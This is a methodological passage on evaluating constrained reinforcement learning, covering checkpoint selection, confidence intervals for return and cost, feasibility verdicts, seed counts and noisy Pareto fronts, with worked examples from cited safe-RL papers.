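Agarwal and colleagues argue that when a team reports the best of ten runs, the method under test is "train ten times and keep the best." The team might defend this choice by pointing out that a real user, such as an engineer training ten policies for a warehouse robot, would also install the best one. But one group of ten runs gives only a single result for this method, so measuring it properly takes several groups of ten. Competing methods should also get ten tries each.

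*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) shows how much the choice of run can matter. Yun, Li and Azizan trained eight methods ten times each on two tasks. In one task, a simulated quadrotor must follow a loop whose top lies above a ceiling it must not cross. The final SAC-Lagrangian policies stayed below the ceiling in 58.6% of episodes overall, but individual runs ranged from safe in no episodes to safe in practically all of them. A paper that reported only the best run could have described SAC-Lagrangian as almost perfectly safe.

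Yun and colleagues report all ten runs in their main tables but use a best run in one side experiment. Their method, PS2-RL, has a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest one from which a backup policy can still recover. To test whether training with the filter helps, they compared the PS2-RL run that flew most accurately with a policy trained without the filter and given it only at test time. Both were safe in every episode, and PS2-RL's errors in position, velocity and orientation were 45%, 44% and 41% lower.

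This comparison uses the best of ten runs for PS2-RL but not for the rival policy. If we use the average of all ten PS2-RL runs instead, the improvements shrink to roughly 33%, 22% and 6%. This check is rough because the best run started from the rival policy, and the other nine may have started from different ones. Training with the filter probably still helps, but by less than the best run suggests.

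### Selecting on some episodes and reporting on others

A team can search for a good checkpoint and still publish unbiased numbers if it keeps the two jobs apart, as with tuning and test seeds:

1. Before training, fix the rule, the number of checkpoints per run and the number of test episodes, and use them for every method.
2. Evaluate the saved checkpoints on a set of selection episodes and pick one checkpoint per run.
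3. Set those scores aside, run each chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes, and report only the new results.
4. Publish the result even if the new cost is above the limit.

In the 20-checkpoint example, the selected policy would get a measured cost close to 27 on 1,000 fresh episodes, and the table would correctly show it as infeasible.

The procedure also requires fairly little simulation. Running 10 episodes for each of 20 checkpoints and 1,000 for the selected one takes 1,200 episodes, compared with 20,000 if every checkpoint is tested for 1,000. With 1,000-step episodes, that is 1.2 million steps instead of 20 million. For a training run of 35 million steps, like those of Spoor and colleagues, evaluation would add about 3% to the simulation instead of 57%.

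Yun and colleagues followed this design. They used ten episodes to select one checkpoint per run, then evaluated it on 1,000 episodes, for a total of 10,000 per method across ten runs. The longer evaluation detected failures that ten episodes would often miss. In a lane-keeping task, a method called MPS was safe in 97.8% of episodes, and a policy with that safety rate has an 80% chance of completing ten episodes without a violation. On the quadrotor task, a method trained with a heavy penalty for violations was safe in 99.9% of episodes, so ten episodes would contain no violations about 99% of the time. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, even 1,000 episodes would contain no violations 37% of the time, which is a good reason to also pool the results of all ten runs.

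Evaluating on fresh episodes corrects the reported number but not a poor choice of checkpoint. Suppose one checkpoint fails in 2% of episodes and its neighbour never fails. Ten episodes will usually show no failures for either, so the team may pick the worse one, and the final table will accurately report a policy that is less safe than the method could have offered. This puts ordinary methods at a disadvantage against PS2-RL, whose filter is meant to make every checkpoint safe, even a badly chosen one. It doesn't explain the large gaps in the PS2-RL results, though, because ten episodes are plenty to notice a policy that fails half the time.

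To help catch the rare failures, the team could test the three most promising checkpoints on another 200 episodes each before choosing one, which would add 600 episodes per run. A policy that fails in 2.2% of episodes would have about a 99% chance of failing at least once in those 200 episodes.

A team that has no separate episodes for the final report should at least say so. *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle wires, selects checkpoints on its evaluation episodes and calls the resulting figures an "optimistic, best-observed estimate".

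*JaxNaviSim* (2026), a ship navigation benchmark, shows how selecting checkpoints and reporting results on separate data can affect rankings. Its main results come from checkpoints chosen on the test data. In an appendix, it trains on data from January to September, selects checkpoints on October and reports results for November and December. For one of the methods, selecting on October data gave a different checkpoint in 8 of 12 runs. When both sets of results were scored on November and December, two methods swapped places in five pairs of results, four of which were collision rates. In all five, the gap between the methods was smaller than the standard deviation between seeds.

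## Seeds and confidence intervals for return and cost together

Once a team has a checkpoint for each run, it usually averages return and cost over the runs. These averages depend partly on which seeds were used, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain they are. If many teams repeated an experiment with new seeds and each computed a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean, which is the average over unlimited runs.

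Some papers print a standard deviation after the ± sign instead. The standard deviation measures how much individual runs differ. It stays about the same as the number of runs grows, while the confidence interval for the mean narrows. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the 95% interval is about ±7 with ten runs and about ±2 with 100.

### Computing an interval from a few runs

If the results of individual runs roughly follow a normal distribution, the standard choice is the t-interval,

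$$\bar C\;\pm\;t_n\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where C̄ is the mean over n runs and s is their standard deviation. For a 95% interval, the multiplier t_n is 4.303 with three runs and 2.262 with ten, and it approaches 1.96 as n grows. It is so large for three runs because a standard deviation estimated from three numbers is itself unreliable.

A bootstrap interval doesn't assume a normal distribution, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends it as the default. It takes four steps:

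1. Draw n runs at random from the n runs available, allowing repeats.
2. Average their results.
3. Repeat this many times, say 10,000.
4. Sort the averages and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

With three runs, this procedure gives intervals that are much too narrow. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs from three with repeats, and one of them (3.7%) picks the lowest run every time. Because 3.7% is more than 2.5%, the lower end of the interval is the lowest run, and the upper end is likewise the highest. If costs are distributed symmetrically around the true mean, all three runs fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

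Suppose three runs have costs of 22, 24 and 29. The 95% bootstrap interval for the mean cost is 22 to 29, and the t-interval is 16 to 34. The t-interval better reflects the uncertainty, but it assumes that costs are normally distributed, and three runs are too few to check that.

### Tools for many tasks and few runs

Agarwal and colleagues designed tools for benchmarks with many tasks and only three to ten runs on each. They first put every task on a common scale. For Atari games, 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the score of an average human.

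Agarwal and colleagues compute their intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each task separately. If there are M tasks with N runs each, every resample contains N runs drawn with replacement from each task. They calculate the summary from all M × N scores and repeat this 50,000 times. The resulting intervals show how much the summary would vary with new runs on the same tasks. To account for different tasks, they resample the tasks as well, which gives much wider intervals.

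They recommend four ways to summarise the scores. In the formulas, x is the score of one run on one task:

| Tool | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | Pool all M × N scores, drop the top and bottom quarters and average the rest | What is typical performance? |
| Performance profile | Share of runs with x > τ, averaged over tasks and plotted for every τ | How are the scores spread out? |
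| Probability of improvement | Share of pairs in which a run of X beats a run of Y (ties count half), averaged over tasks | How often is X better than Y? |
| Optimality gap | Average of max(0, γ − x), usually with γ = 1 | How far do scores fall short of a target? |

With 26 games and ten runs per game, for example, the IQM drops the 65 highest and 65 lowest scores and averages the remaining 130. A few very high scores on one game can dominate an ordinary mean but have little influence on the IQM. The usual alternative, the median over games, ignores most of the data, so an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median.

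To find out how much small samples distort results, Agarwal and colleagues drew small groups at random from their 100 runs per game on Atari 100k, treating each group as the results of a separate paper. Published medians had put the algorithm OTR ahead of DER, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be better. The median was also biased in small samples. For another algorithm, SPR, the expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over a rival.

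They also compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had artificially raised. Using medians, they needed about 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement and 100 to detect a 10% one. Even with no improvement, two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%. Using the IQM, they needed far fewer runs to detect the same improvements.

In another experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested the intervals by drawing 10,000 small samples from 200 runs of DER and counting how many intervals contained the value for all 200. With ten runs per game, bootstrap intervals for the median and the IQM contained that value about as often as their confidence level implied, but with three runs they were too narrow. Intervals for the mean score on a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 weren't enough.

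The result for single games is the important one for safety. Pooling tasks makes an interval for typical return much tighter, but pooling their costs hides violations on individual tasks.

The same tools weakened many published claims on other benchmarks. On six simulated robot tasks, most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones they were said to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, one method had only a 40% to 50% chance of outperforming a method it had reportedly beaten.

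### What happens when the tools are applied to cost

Tools that work well for return can hide exactly what a safety measure should reveal. Suppose a method has five runs with costs of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 100, and the limit is d = 25:

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean cost | 24 |
| Median cost | 5 |
| IQM of cost | 5 |
| Share of runs over the limit | 20% |
| Mean excess over d | 15 |
| Cost of the worst run | 100 |

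The method's mean cost is just inside the limit. The IQM makes the method look very safe because it drops the lowest and highest runs and averages the other three, which each have a cost of 5. The run at four times the limit matters most to anyone deploying the method, but the IQM would still be 5 even if that run's cost were 10,000.

More data doesn't fix this. With eight tasks and ten runs each, the IQM of cost drops the 20 highest of the 80 values. A method could exceed the cost limit by a factor of ten in every run on two tasks, and the IQM would exclude all 20 of those runs.

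*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar objection even for return. Its DQN experiments produced rare but catastrophic runs in nearly every task. In one task, some agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. Dropping such runs hides a real weakness of the algorithm. The paper considers the IQM most useful across collections of tasks, because it keeps a few trivial or impossible tasks from distorting the comparison. That justifies using the IQM for return across a benchmark, but not for cost.

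The probability of improvement has a different weakness because it ignores the size of a difference. If a rival method had a cost of 6 in every run, the method with the five runs above would have the lower cost in 80% of pairs. It would therefore appear safer, although its mean cost is four times as high.

The other two tools work well with small changes. Dividing each run's cost by d and plotting the share of runs above each level τ gives a performance profile for cost, on which a lower curve is better. Its value at τ = 1 is the share of runs that break the limit, here 20%. The optimality gap becomes the average of max(0, C − d), or the mean excess. It rests on the premise that improvements beyond a target have no value, which Ray and colleagues also used to justify a hard cost limit. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest averaging the worst quarter of runs to measure progress on the hardest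 tasks. For cost, that would be the quarter with the highest costs, which would make the failures prominent in the table.

A bootstrap interval for the mean cost does register the bad run. Each resample contains it k times, where k follows a binomial distribution with five draws and a probability of 0.2, and the resampled mean is 5 + 19k. The mean stays within the limit if k is 0 or 1, which happens with probability

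$$0.8^5+5(0.2)(0.8^4)\approx 0.74.$$

The 95% interval runs from 5 to 62, so these five runs say very little about the true mean.

The 74% is not the probability that the method is feasible, because the bootstrap treats the five runs as the whole population, with exactly one unsafe run in five. If unsafe runs always have a cost of 100 and safe runs always have a cost of 5, the true mean cost is above 25 when more than 21% of runs are unsafe. One unsafe run out of five is compatible with a true share of unsafe runs anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

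A small experiment may also contain no unsafe runs, and then no method of resampling can reveal them. These are the chances of that happening:

| True share of unsafe runs | 3 seeds | 5 seeds | 10 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

With three seeds, a method that fails in a fifth of its runs will show no failures more often than not. If all three runs have a cost of 5, the bootstrap interval is 5 to 5, which suggests there is no uncertainty.

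*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of the 5% row, in which about one DQN run in twenty did very badly on a small navigation task. A sample of ten runs contained none of the bad runs, and several standard 95% intervals missed the true mean. A more cautious type of interval did contain it, but was so wide that the team needed up to 1,000 runs to tell DQN apart from another algorithm, compared with 30 using the bootstrap.

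Someone who plans to train only one policy may care more about the range of individual runs than about the mean. A tolerance interval describes that range, for example by giving limits that contain 90% of all runs with 95% confidence. For cost, only the upper limit matters, and the simplest choice is the highest cost observed. All n runs fall below the true 90th percentile with probability 0.9ⁿ, which drops under 5% at n = 29. A team therefore needs 29 runs to say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of future runs will have a cost no higher than the highest it has observed.

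### Resampling return and cost as pairs

Because riskier policies often earn more, a run's return and cost tend to be related. To preserve that relationship, the bootstrap should draw whole runs:

1. List every run as a pair (R, C).
2. Draw n pairs at random, allowing repeats.
3. Average their returns and their costs, which gives one point in the return-cost plane.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and keep all the points.

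Keeping each run's return and cost paired doesn't change the separate intervals for mean return and mean cost, but it matters for any statement about both at once. Suppose five of ten runs have a return of 20 and a cost of 40, while the other five have a return of 10 and a cost of 10. The mean return is 15 and the mean cost is 25, exactly at a limit of d = 25. How likely is a new set of ten runs to have a higher mean return and still meet the limit?

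If each run's return and cost stay paired, no resample has a mean return above 15 and also meets the cost limit of 25. A resample's mean return exceeds 15 only if it contains more than five of the risky runs, and then its mean cost exceeds 25. Resampling returns and costs separately breaks up the pairs. Then 38% of resamples have a mean return above 15 and 62% meet the limit, so about 23% appear to do both.

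Trimming can also separate a run's return from its cost. The IQM of return drops the runs with extreme returns, and the IQM of cost drops the runs with extreme costs. These may be different runs, so the two numbers in a table row can come from different groups of policies. A team that reports the IQM of return over a benchmark should also give the mean return and mean cost of the same runs.

The useful interval for comparing two methods is the one for their difference, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. To compute it, the team repeatedly resamples each method's runs independently and calculates the differences in mean return and mean cost from the same resampled runs.

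Using the same seeds for both methods usually doesn't justify treating their runs as matched pairs. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER 100 times, then another 100 times with the same seeds, and found little correlation between the two sets of scores. Calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly from one run to the next, so two runs with the same seed can produce different scores.

### Feasible, infeasible or undecided

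A table that marks a method as safe whenever its average cost is at most d gives a firm answer even when the data don't support one. Three verdicts are better than two:

| 95% interval for mean cost | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely at or below d | Feasible |
| Entirely above d | Infeasible |
| Contains values on both sides of d | Undecided |

The study by Spoor and colleagues that compared three ways of setting λ gives a good test, since it has ten seeds per setting and reports standard deviations. On PointGoal1 with d = 25, PPO with a fixed λ had a cost of 25.48 ± 1.82, and PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 25.52 ± 0.56. Multiplying each standard deviation by 2.262/√10, or about 0.72, turns these figures into 95% t-intervals:

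| Method | Return | Cost | Verdict at d = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 23.1 to 24.5 | 24.2 to 26.8 | Undecided |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.5 to 24.2 | 25.1 to 25.9 | Infeasible |
| PID | 24.2 to 25.2 | 29.4 to 32.3 | Infeasible |

The first two methods have almost the same average cost but get different verdicts because PPO-Lagrangian's runs were more consistent. This makes the evidence that its mean cost is above 25 stronger, but the interval also shows that the excess is probably less than 1. Most engineers would prefer that to a method whose excess could be nearly 2, so a table should print the interval next to the verdict.

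The fixed λ would need nearly 60 seeds to be firmly judged infeasible, assuming its average and standard deviation stayed the same. Few teams would run that many seeds to settle an excess of 0.48.

The same calculation for all four Point tasks at both limits gives 24 verdicts, of which 6 are feasible, 6 are infeasible and 12 are undecided. In 7 of the 12 undecided cases the average cost was within the limit, so an ordinary table would show them as safe. One of these is PID, the winner on Circle at d = 25, whose interval is 18.6 to 28.1. (The calculation assumes roughly normal costs, and one of the infeasible verdicts is so close that a slightly different formula for the standard deviation would change it to undecided.)

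Methods that steer cost towards the limit d are likely to get many undecided verdicts, because the better they work, the closer their true cost is to d and the harder it is to tell whether it is above or below. Training with a slightly stricter limit would make a clear "feasible" verdict more likely.

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests that sort results into "significant" and "not significant", partly because people misread a lack of evidence as evidence of no difference. The same objection could apply to using three verdicts, but the cost limit already divides policies into two classes, and researchers will keep marking methods as safe in their tables. An "undecided" verdict at least prevents a noisy result from counting as a pass. Without it, a team could improve its chances of being called safe by running fewer seeds.

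The verdict concerns only the mean, and it can be wrong when the sample contains no bad runs. If 80% of runs have a cost of 5 and 20% have a cost of 200, the true mean is 44, well above the limit. A sample of three seeds would still contain no bad runs 51% of the time, and the verdict would then be a confident "feasible". The same row should therefore include the number of runs above d and the number of seeds.

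### Runs and episodes are different samples

A team can reduce uncertainty by testing each policy for more episodes or by training more policies. These reduce different kinds of uncertainty. If there are n runs with m test episodes each, the variance of the overall mean cost is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar C)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{nm},$$

where σ_run is the standard deviation of the policies' true costs and σ_ep is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. Extra episodes shrink only the second term.

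Suppose σ_run is 5 and σ_ep is 15. Five runs with 50 episodes each give a standard error of 2.4. Raising the number of episodes to 1,000 per run lowers it to 2.2, while doubling the number of runs instead lowers it to 1.7. Extra episodes take little compute because they need no training, but after a certain point they barely make a comparison between methods more precise.

Episodes matter more when the question is how often one particular policy fails. Suppose it completes n independent episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record:

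$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Episodes without a violation | Violation rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A policy with no failures in 50 episodes could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%. Readers can't see this uncertainty if a table reports "0%" without the number of episodes.

Pooling episodes from several runs can give a bound that is too low, because episodes from the same run share a policy and so aren't independent tests of the training method. Suppose each training run has a 10% chance of producing a policy that fails in half its episodes, and otherwise produces one that never fails. The overall violation rate is 5%, but ten runs have a 35% chance of producing only policies that never fail. If the team tests each policy for 50 episodes, it will then report 500 clean episodes and an upper bound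 of about 0.6%, roughly an eighth of the true rate.

For a claim about the training method, the sample is ten runs. If none of them is unsafe, the share of unsafe runs could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With three runs, it could be as high as 63%. The bounds for a single policy and for the method are both worth reporting, as long as they are clearly labeled in the table.

On the Hard setting of the MetaDrive experiments in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, the CLIP bonus cut the catastrophe rate by 12.2 percentage points, with ten runs of 50 test episodes for each method. Treating all 500 episodes per method as independent would give a 95% interval of about 6.9 to 17.5 points for the reduction. Tetteh and Fleming instead resampled whole runs and got 3.2 to 21.8 points, an interval about 1.7 times as wide. Both intervals exclude zero, but the second includes reductions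 so small that few people would add an image model to get them.

### How many seeds are enough?

Tomilin and colleagues used the speed of CRAX to measure how quickly intervals narrow. They trained all eight of their methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each of the eight tasks. For each result, they divided half the width of the 95% interval by the mean, so a value of 40% means that the interval extends 40% above and below the mean. The averages over tasks and methods were:

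| Seeds | Half-width as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

The intervals narrowed more slowly after five seeds. Their widths also differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

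On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs happened to agree. A team that stopped at three seeds because the results looked stable would have underestimated the uncertainty. Any rule for adding seeds should therefore start from a larger minimum, such as five or ten.

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that running more than five seeds adds little on most tasks. Five seeds may be enough to detect that one method's return is twice another's, but they are rarely enough to tell whether a method meets the cost limit when its cost is close to it. If the average half-width of 22% applied to a cost of 25, the interval would be 19.5 to 30.5. CRAX's summary counts PPO-Lagrangian as safe on the easiest level of Point Goal, where its average cost of 24.9 is only 0.1 below the limit. Even a half-width of 5% would give an interval of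 23.7 to 26.1, which is too wide to show whether the true average is below the limit.

The CRAX figures average the results for reward and cost, so they don't show how many seeds are needed to estimate cost alone. Dividing the interval's half-width by the mean is also awkward for cost. An average cost of 0.4 with an interval of 0 to 0.8 has a half-width of 100% of the mean, yet it is clearly far below a limit of 25. For feasibility, comparing the half-width with the distance between the mean and the limit d is more sensible.

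Repeating an entire experiment is a more direct test, and Tetteh and Fleming did this on MetaDrive. They trained the version with the CLIP bonus again in the same configuration, with five seeds per setting. The catastrophe rates differed from those in the first set of runs by 7.5 points on Easy, 6.8 on Medium and 8.2 on Hard. On the four Hard seeds that both sets used, the difference was 11.5 points, nearly as large as the 12.2-point effect they were trying to measure.

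These differences are roughly what we would expect from the interval on Hard. Its width implies that a set of ten runs and a set of five runs of the same method would typically differ by about 6 points, so a difference of 8.2 is not surprising. Tetteh and Fleming reasonably treat the direction of the effect as detectable but the estimate of its size as imprecise. A team with three seeds per method could easily have found an effect of 20 points or none at all.

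The comparison on Easy, where the CLIP bonus appeared to make driving more dangerous, had only three seeds per method. The catastrophe rate rose by 18.7 points, with a bootstrap interval of 5.3 to 35.3 that excluded zero. But bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow, and an exact permutation test is more cautious. It computes the fraction of all divisions of the six runs into two groups of three that produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. There are only 20 such divisions, so the one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1/20, or 0.05, even if every run of one method is worse than every run of the other. With four runs per method, there are 70 divisions and the minimum falls to about 0.014.

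## Building a Pareto front from training runs

A team can show a method's whole return-cost curve by training the method at many settings and keeping the undominated results. These points are an estimate of the method's Pareto front, and readers can use them to look up the return to expect at their own cost limit.

### The procedure

1. Before training, choose a grid of cost limits or of fixed values of λ. A grid of limits should run from a strict one up to the cost of unconstrained PPO, since looser limits aren't binding.
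2. Train the same number of seeds at every setting.
3. Run each final policy on fresh episodes and record its return and cost.
4. Average the returns and costs over the seeds at each setting, which gives one point per setting.
5. Remove every point that another point dominates.
6. Resample the runs within each setting (the bootstrap again), repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, and plot the spread of the resulting fronts.

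Training with eight cost limits and five seeds takes 40 runs per method and task, instead of the five needed for a single limit. CRAX takes 13 minutes per run on Reacher Reach, so all 40 would take just under nine hours on one GPU.

A grid of cost limits is usually more useful than a grid of λ values. Nobody knows in advance what cost a given λ will produce, so the points may bunch together, and some methods have no λ. A grid of limits spreads the points along the cost axis and tests how well the method adjusts to each limit.

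Papers should list the points they remove in step 5. When Spoor and colleagues loosened the cost limit on Ant from 25 to 400, PPO-Lagrangian's cost rose but its return fell. A filtered plot would omit the result at 400, so readers wouldn't learn that loosening the limit made the method worse.

On Hopper, the filter removes too little. The same two limits gave returns of 1,682.5 and 1,682.9, at costs of 24.5 and 357.8. The looser limit stays on the front because its return is 0.4 higher, although the standard deviation between its runs was 141. In step 6, it would drop out of about half the resampled fronts, a sign that the extra cost brought no measurable increase in return.

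A plot of several methods at one setting each doesn't show any method's front, though it can look like one. If every method trained with d = 25, the differences in cost mostly show how far each one missed the limit, not what a user would get by choosing a different limit. Comparing fronts requires a separate curve for each method, with the same grid and the same number of seeds.

### Why the ideal front is concave

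Suppose one policy has an expected cost of C₁ and return of R₁, and another has C₂ and R₂. Before each episode, flip a weighted coin that picks the first policy with probability p, then follow the chosen policy to the end. The expected results are

$$J_C=pC_1+(1-p)C_2,\qquad J_R=pR_1+(1-p)R_2.$$

As p goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the straight line between the two policies. Every point on a line between two achievable points is therefore achievable, which makes the achievable set convex. The front is the upper edge of this set, so it is concave, meaning it can flatten as cost rises but never get steeper. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, the set is a polygon whose corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

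Training with a fixed λ maximises the score R − λC. Points with the same score s lie on the line R = s + λC, which has slope λ, so the maximum score corresponds to the highest such line that still touches the achievable set. A large λ gives a steep line that touches the front at a low cost, and a small λ gives a shallow line that touches it at a higher cost.

This picture also shows how a sweep over λ can miss most of a front. Suppose a delivery robot has three deterministic policies at the corners of its front:

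| Policy | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 10 | 12 |
| Shortcut | 50 | 20 |

The front has a slope of 1.2 between staying put and the detour, and 0.2 between the detour and the shortcut. Staying put is therefore optimal for any λ above 1.2, the detour for any λ between 0.2 and 1.2, and the shortcut for any λ below 0.2. Spoor and colleagues tried 25 values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. On this task, four of those values would produce the shortcut, nine the detour and twelve staying put, and none would produce a point in between.

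With a cost limit of 25, the best choice is to take the detour in 62.5% of episodes and the shortcut in the rest, for a return of 15. At λ = 0.2, this mixture, the detour, and the shortcut all score 10, so training does not favor the mixture. A result known as zero duality gap, for which Spoor and colleagues cite a proof, guarantees that the best Lagrangian score equals the best return within the limit, which here is 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 15. But a policy that achieves this score may leave most of the cost limit unused or, like the shortcut, exceed it.

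PPO-Lagrangian has the same problem when its cost limit falls on a straight stretch of the front. If it fully optimised the policy after each change in λ, it would switch between the detour and the shortcut as λ moved above and below 0.2, and its cost would equal 25 only when averaged over time.

Many engineers wouldn't want a robot that chooses at random whether to drive dangerously. If they accept only deterministic policies, the front is a set of separate points, and varying λ can miss some of them. Suppose a fourth policy has a cost of 30 and a return of 15. No other policy dominates it, and it is the best single policy for a cost limit of 30. But it beats the detour only if λ is below 0.15 and the shortcut only if λ is above 0.25, so it isn't optimal for any value of λ.

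*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that even a fine grid of reward weights can miss points on the Pareto front. In Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world, an agent trades off the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, and each of the ten treasures gives one point on the true front. A sweep of 101 evenly spaced weights found eight of the ten points. Abdolmaleki and colleagues expect that better-chosen weights would find all ten. Their own method, which limits each objective's influence on the policy instead of weighting rewards, found all ten, but with 303 settings instead of 101.

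### Where real training departs from the ideal

Neural networks can't represent every policy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out that policies for continuous control usually output either a single action or a bell-shaped distribution around one. Such a policy can't pass a pillar on the left half the time and on the right the other half, and aiming between the two would hit the pillar. One network's achievable results therefore needn't form a convex set, even though choosing randomly between two trained networks could still achieve, on average, any point on the line between their results.

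Training can also stop at a poor policy. In a test with three possible actions, Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that fixed weights quickly drove the policy to a single action, while their method could reach a mixture. They suspect that settling on one action early makes good compromises harder to find on difficult tasks.

The Hopper curve from Spoor and colleagues gets steeper again above a cost of about 300, which a true front can't do. Either some policies in the middle are worse than choosing at random between the policies on either side, or noise and smoothing distorted the curve. It is safer to call such a curve an empirical front, meaning the best this training procedure found.

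How to join the points depends on whether users would accept choosing between two policies at random. If they would, straight lines between the points are correct for average return and cost. If not, the plot should use steps, with the return staying flat until the cost limit is high enough to allow the next policy. Fonseca and Fleming (1996) recommend steps in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers* because nobody knows whether a solution exists between two measured ones.

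### How noise creates a false front

If ten runs are equally good and differ only through independent random errors in return and cost, about three of them will look undominated.

To see why, sort the runs from highest to lowest return. The run in place k is undominated only if its cost is lower than the costs of all k − 1 runs above it. Since cost is independent of return, the chance that it has the lowest cost of those k runs is 1/k. The expected number of undominated runs is therefore

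$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1{10}\approx 2.9.$$

Díaz and Golin (2018), in *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions*, give this as a known result for any two independent coordinates. If errors in return and cost rise together, as they may when some runs learn riskier behaviour, even more runs look undominated. In the extreme case, where a higher return always comes with a higher cost, all ten runs look undominated.

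Noise alone can produce a Pareto front that looks like a real tradeoff. Suppose every run has a true return of 15 and a true cost of 25, with normal errors whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. On average, the run with the highest measured return will have a return of about 16.5 and a cost of 25, while the run with the lowest measured cost will have a cost of about 17.3 and a return of 15. A reader would conclude that giving up 1.5 in return lowers cost by nearly 8, although no such tradeoff exists.

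This is why the procedure averages first and filters afterwards. Suppose a team has ten settings with ten seeds each, and the settings make no difference at all:

| | Filter all 100 runs | Average by setting, then filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected undominated points | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Highest return (truth: 15) | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Lowest cost (truth: 25) | 12.5 | 22.6 |

Averaging makes the false front much smaller but doesn't remove it. Among ten equally good averaged points, an expected 2.9 still appear to be on the Pareto front, so the plot needs uncertainty bands even when each point averages many seeds.

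If the differences between runs are real, a Pareto front built from all 100 runs shows what a user could get by training 100 times and keeping the best policies, and the paper should describe it that way.

Another safeguard is to test the selected points again. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, a 2011 study from outside reinforcement learning, reports that simulations with more noise produced fronts that looked reasonable but did not reappear when the selected solutions were evaluated again. In reinforcement learning, running a policy on new episodes corrects errors in measuring that policy, but a claim about a training setting requires training again with new seeds.

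*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) distinguishes three errors that noise can cause. A dominated solution may get onto the front, a good one may drop off it, and a user may pick the wrong solution from the front because its numbers are inaccurate. Retesting only the settings on the front can't recover a good one that dropped off, so it makes sense to also retest settings that narrowly missed the front.

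Branke also showed that noise can improve a front's score under a common scoring method. For each of many possible user preferences, the method takes the measured result of the solution that looks best, then averages these results. Lower scores are better. When Branke increased the noise twentyfold, the score improved from 12.7 to 7.1, although the solutions hadn't changed. Branke then picked each user's solution using the noisy values but scored it by its true values. This corrected score got slightly worse, from 13.0 to 13.4.

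### Attainment curves

Repeating the whole experiment gives a different front each time. Plotting all the fronts together soon becomes unreadable, and plotting one "representative" front leaves the choice to the researcher. The empirical attainment function summarises them by giving, for each target, the share of repeated experiments that reach it. Fonseca and Fleming introduced the idea, and López-Ibáñez, Stützle and Paquete (2010), in *Graphical Tools for the Analysis of Bi-objective Optimization Algorithms*, credit the formal definition to a 2001 paper by Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall. For a target cost c and return r, it is

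$$\alpha(c,r)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\text{experiment } i \text{ has a policy with cost}\le c\text{ and return}\ge r\big].$$

One experiment here means one training run at every setting in the grid. With two measures, the curves are easy to draw:

1. For each experiment, find the highest return among policies with a cost of at most c.
2. Sort these n returns from highest to lowest.
3. Take the return in place n/2, rounded up, for the median curve, and those in places n/4 and 3n/4, also rounded up, for the quartile curves.
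4. Repeat for every cost at which a return changes, and join the results with steps.

Here is an example with five experiments, one of which found no policy with a cost of 10 or less:

| | Cost ≤ 10 | Cost ≤ 25 | Cost ≤ 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| Experiment 2 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiment 3 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| Experiment 4 | none | 9 | 16 |
| Experiment 5 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
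| 25% curve | 8 | 15 | 19 |
| Median curve | 7 | 14 | 18 |
| 75% curve | 6 | 13 | 17 |

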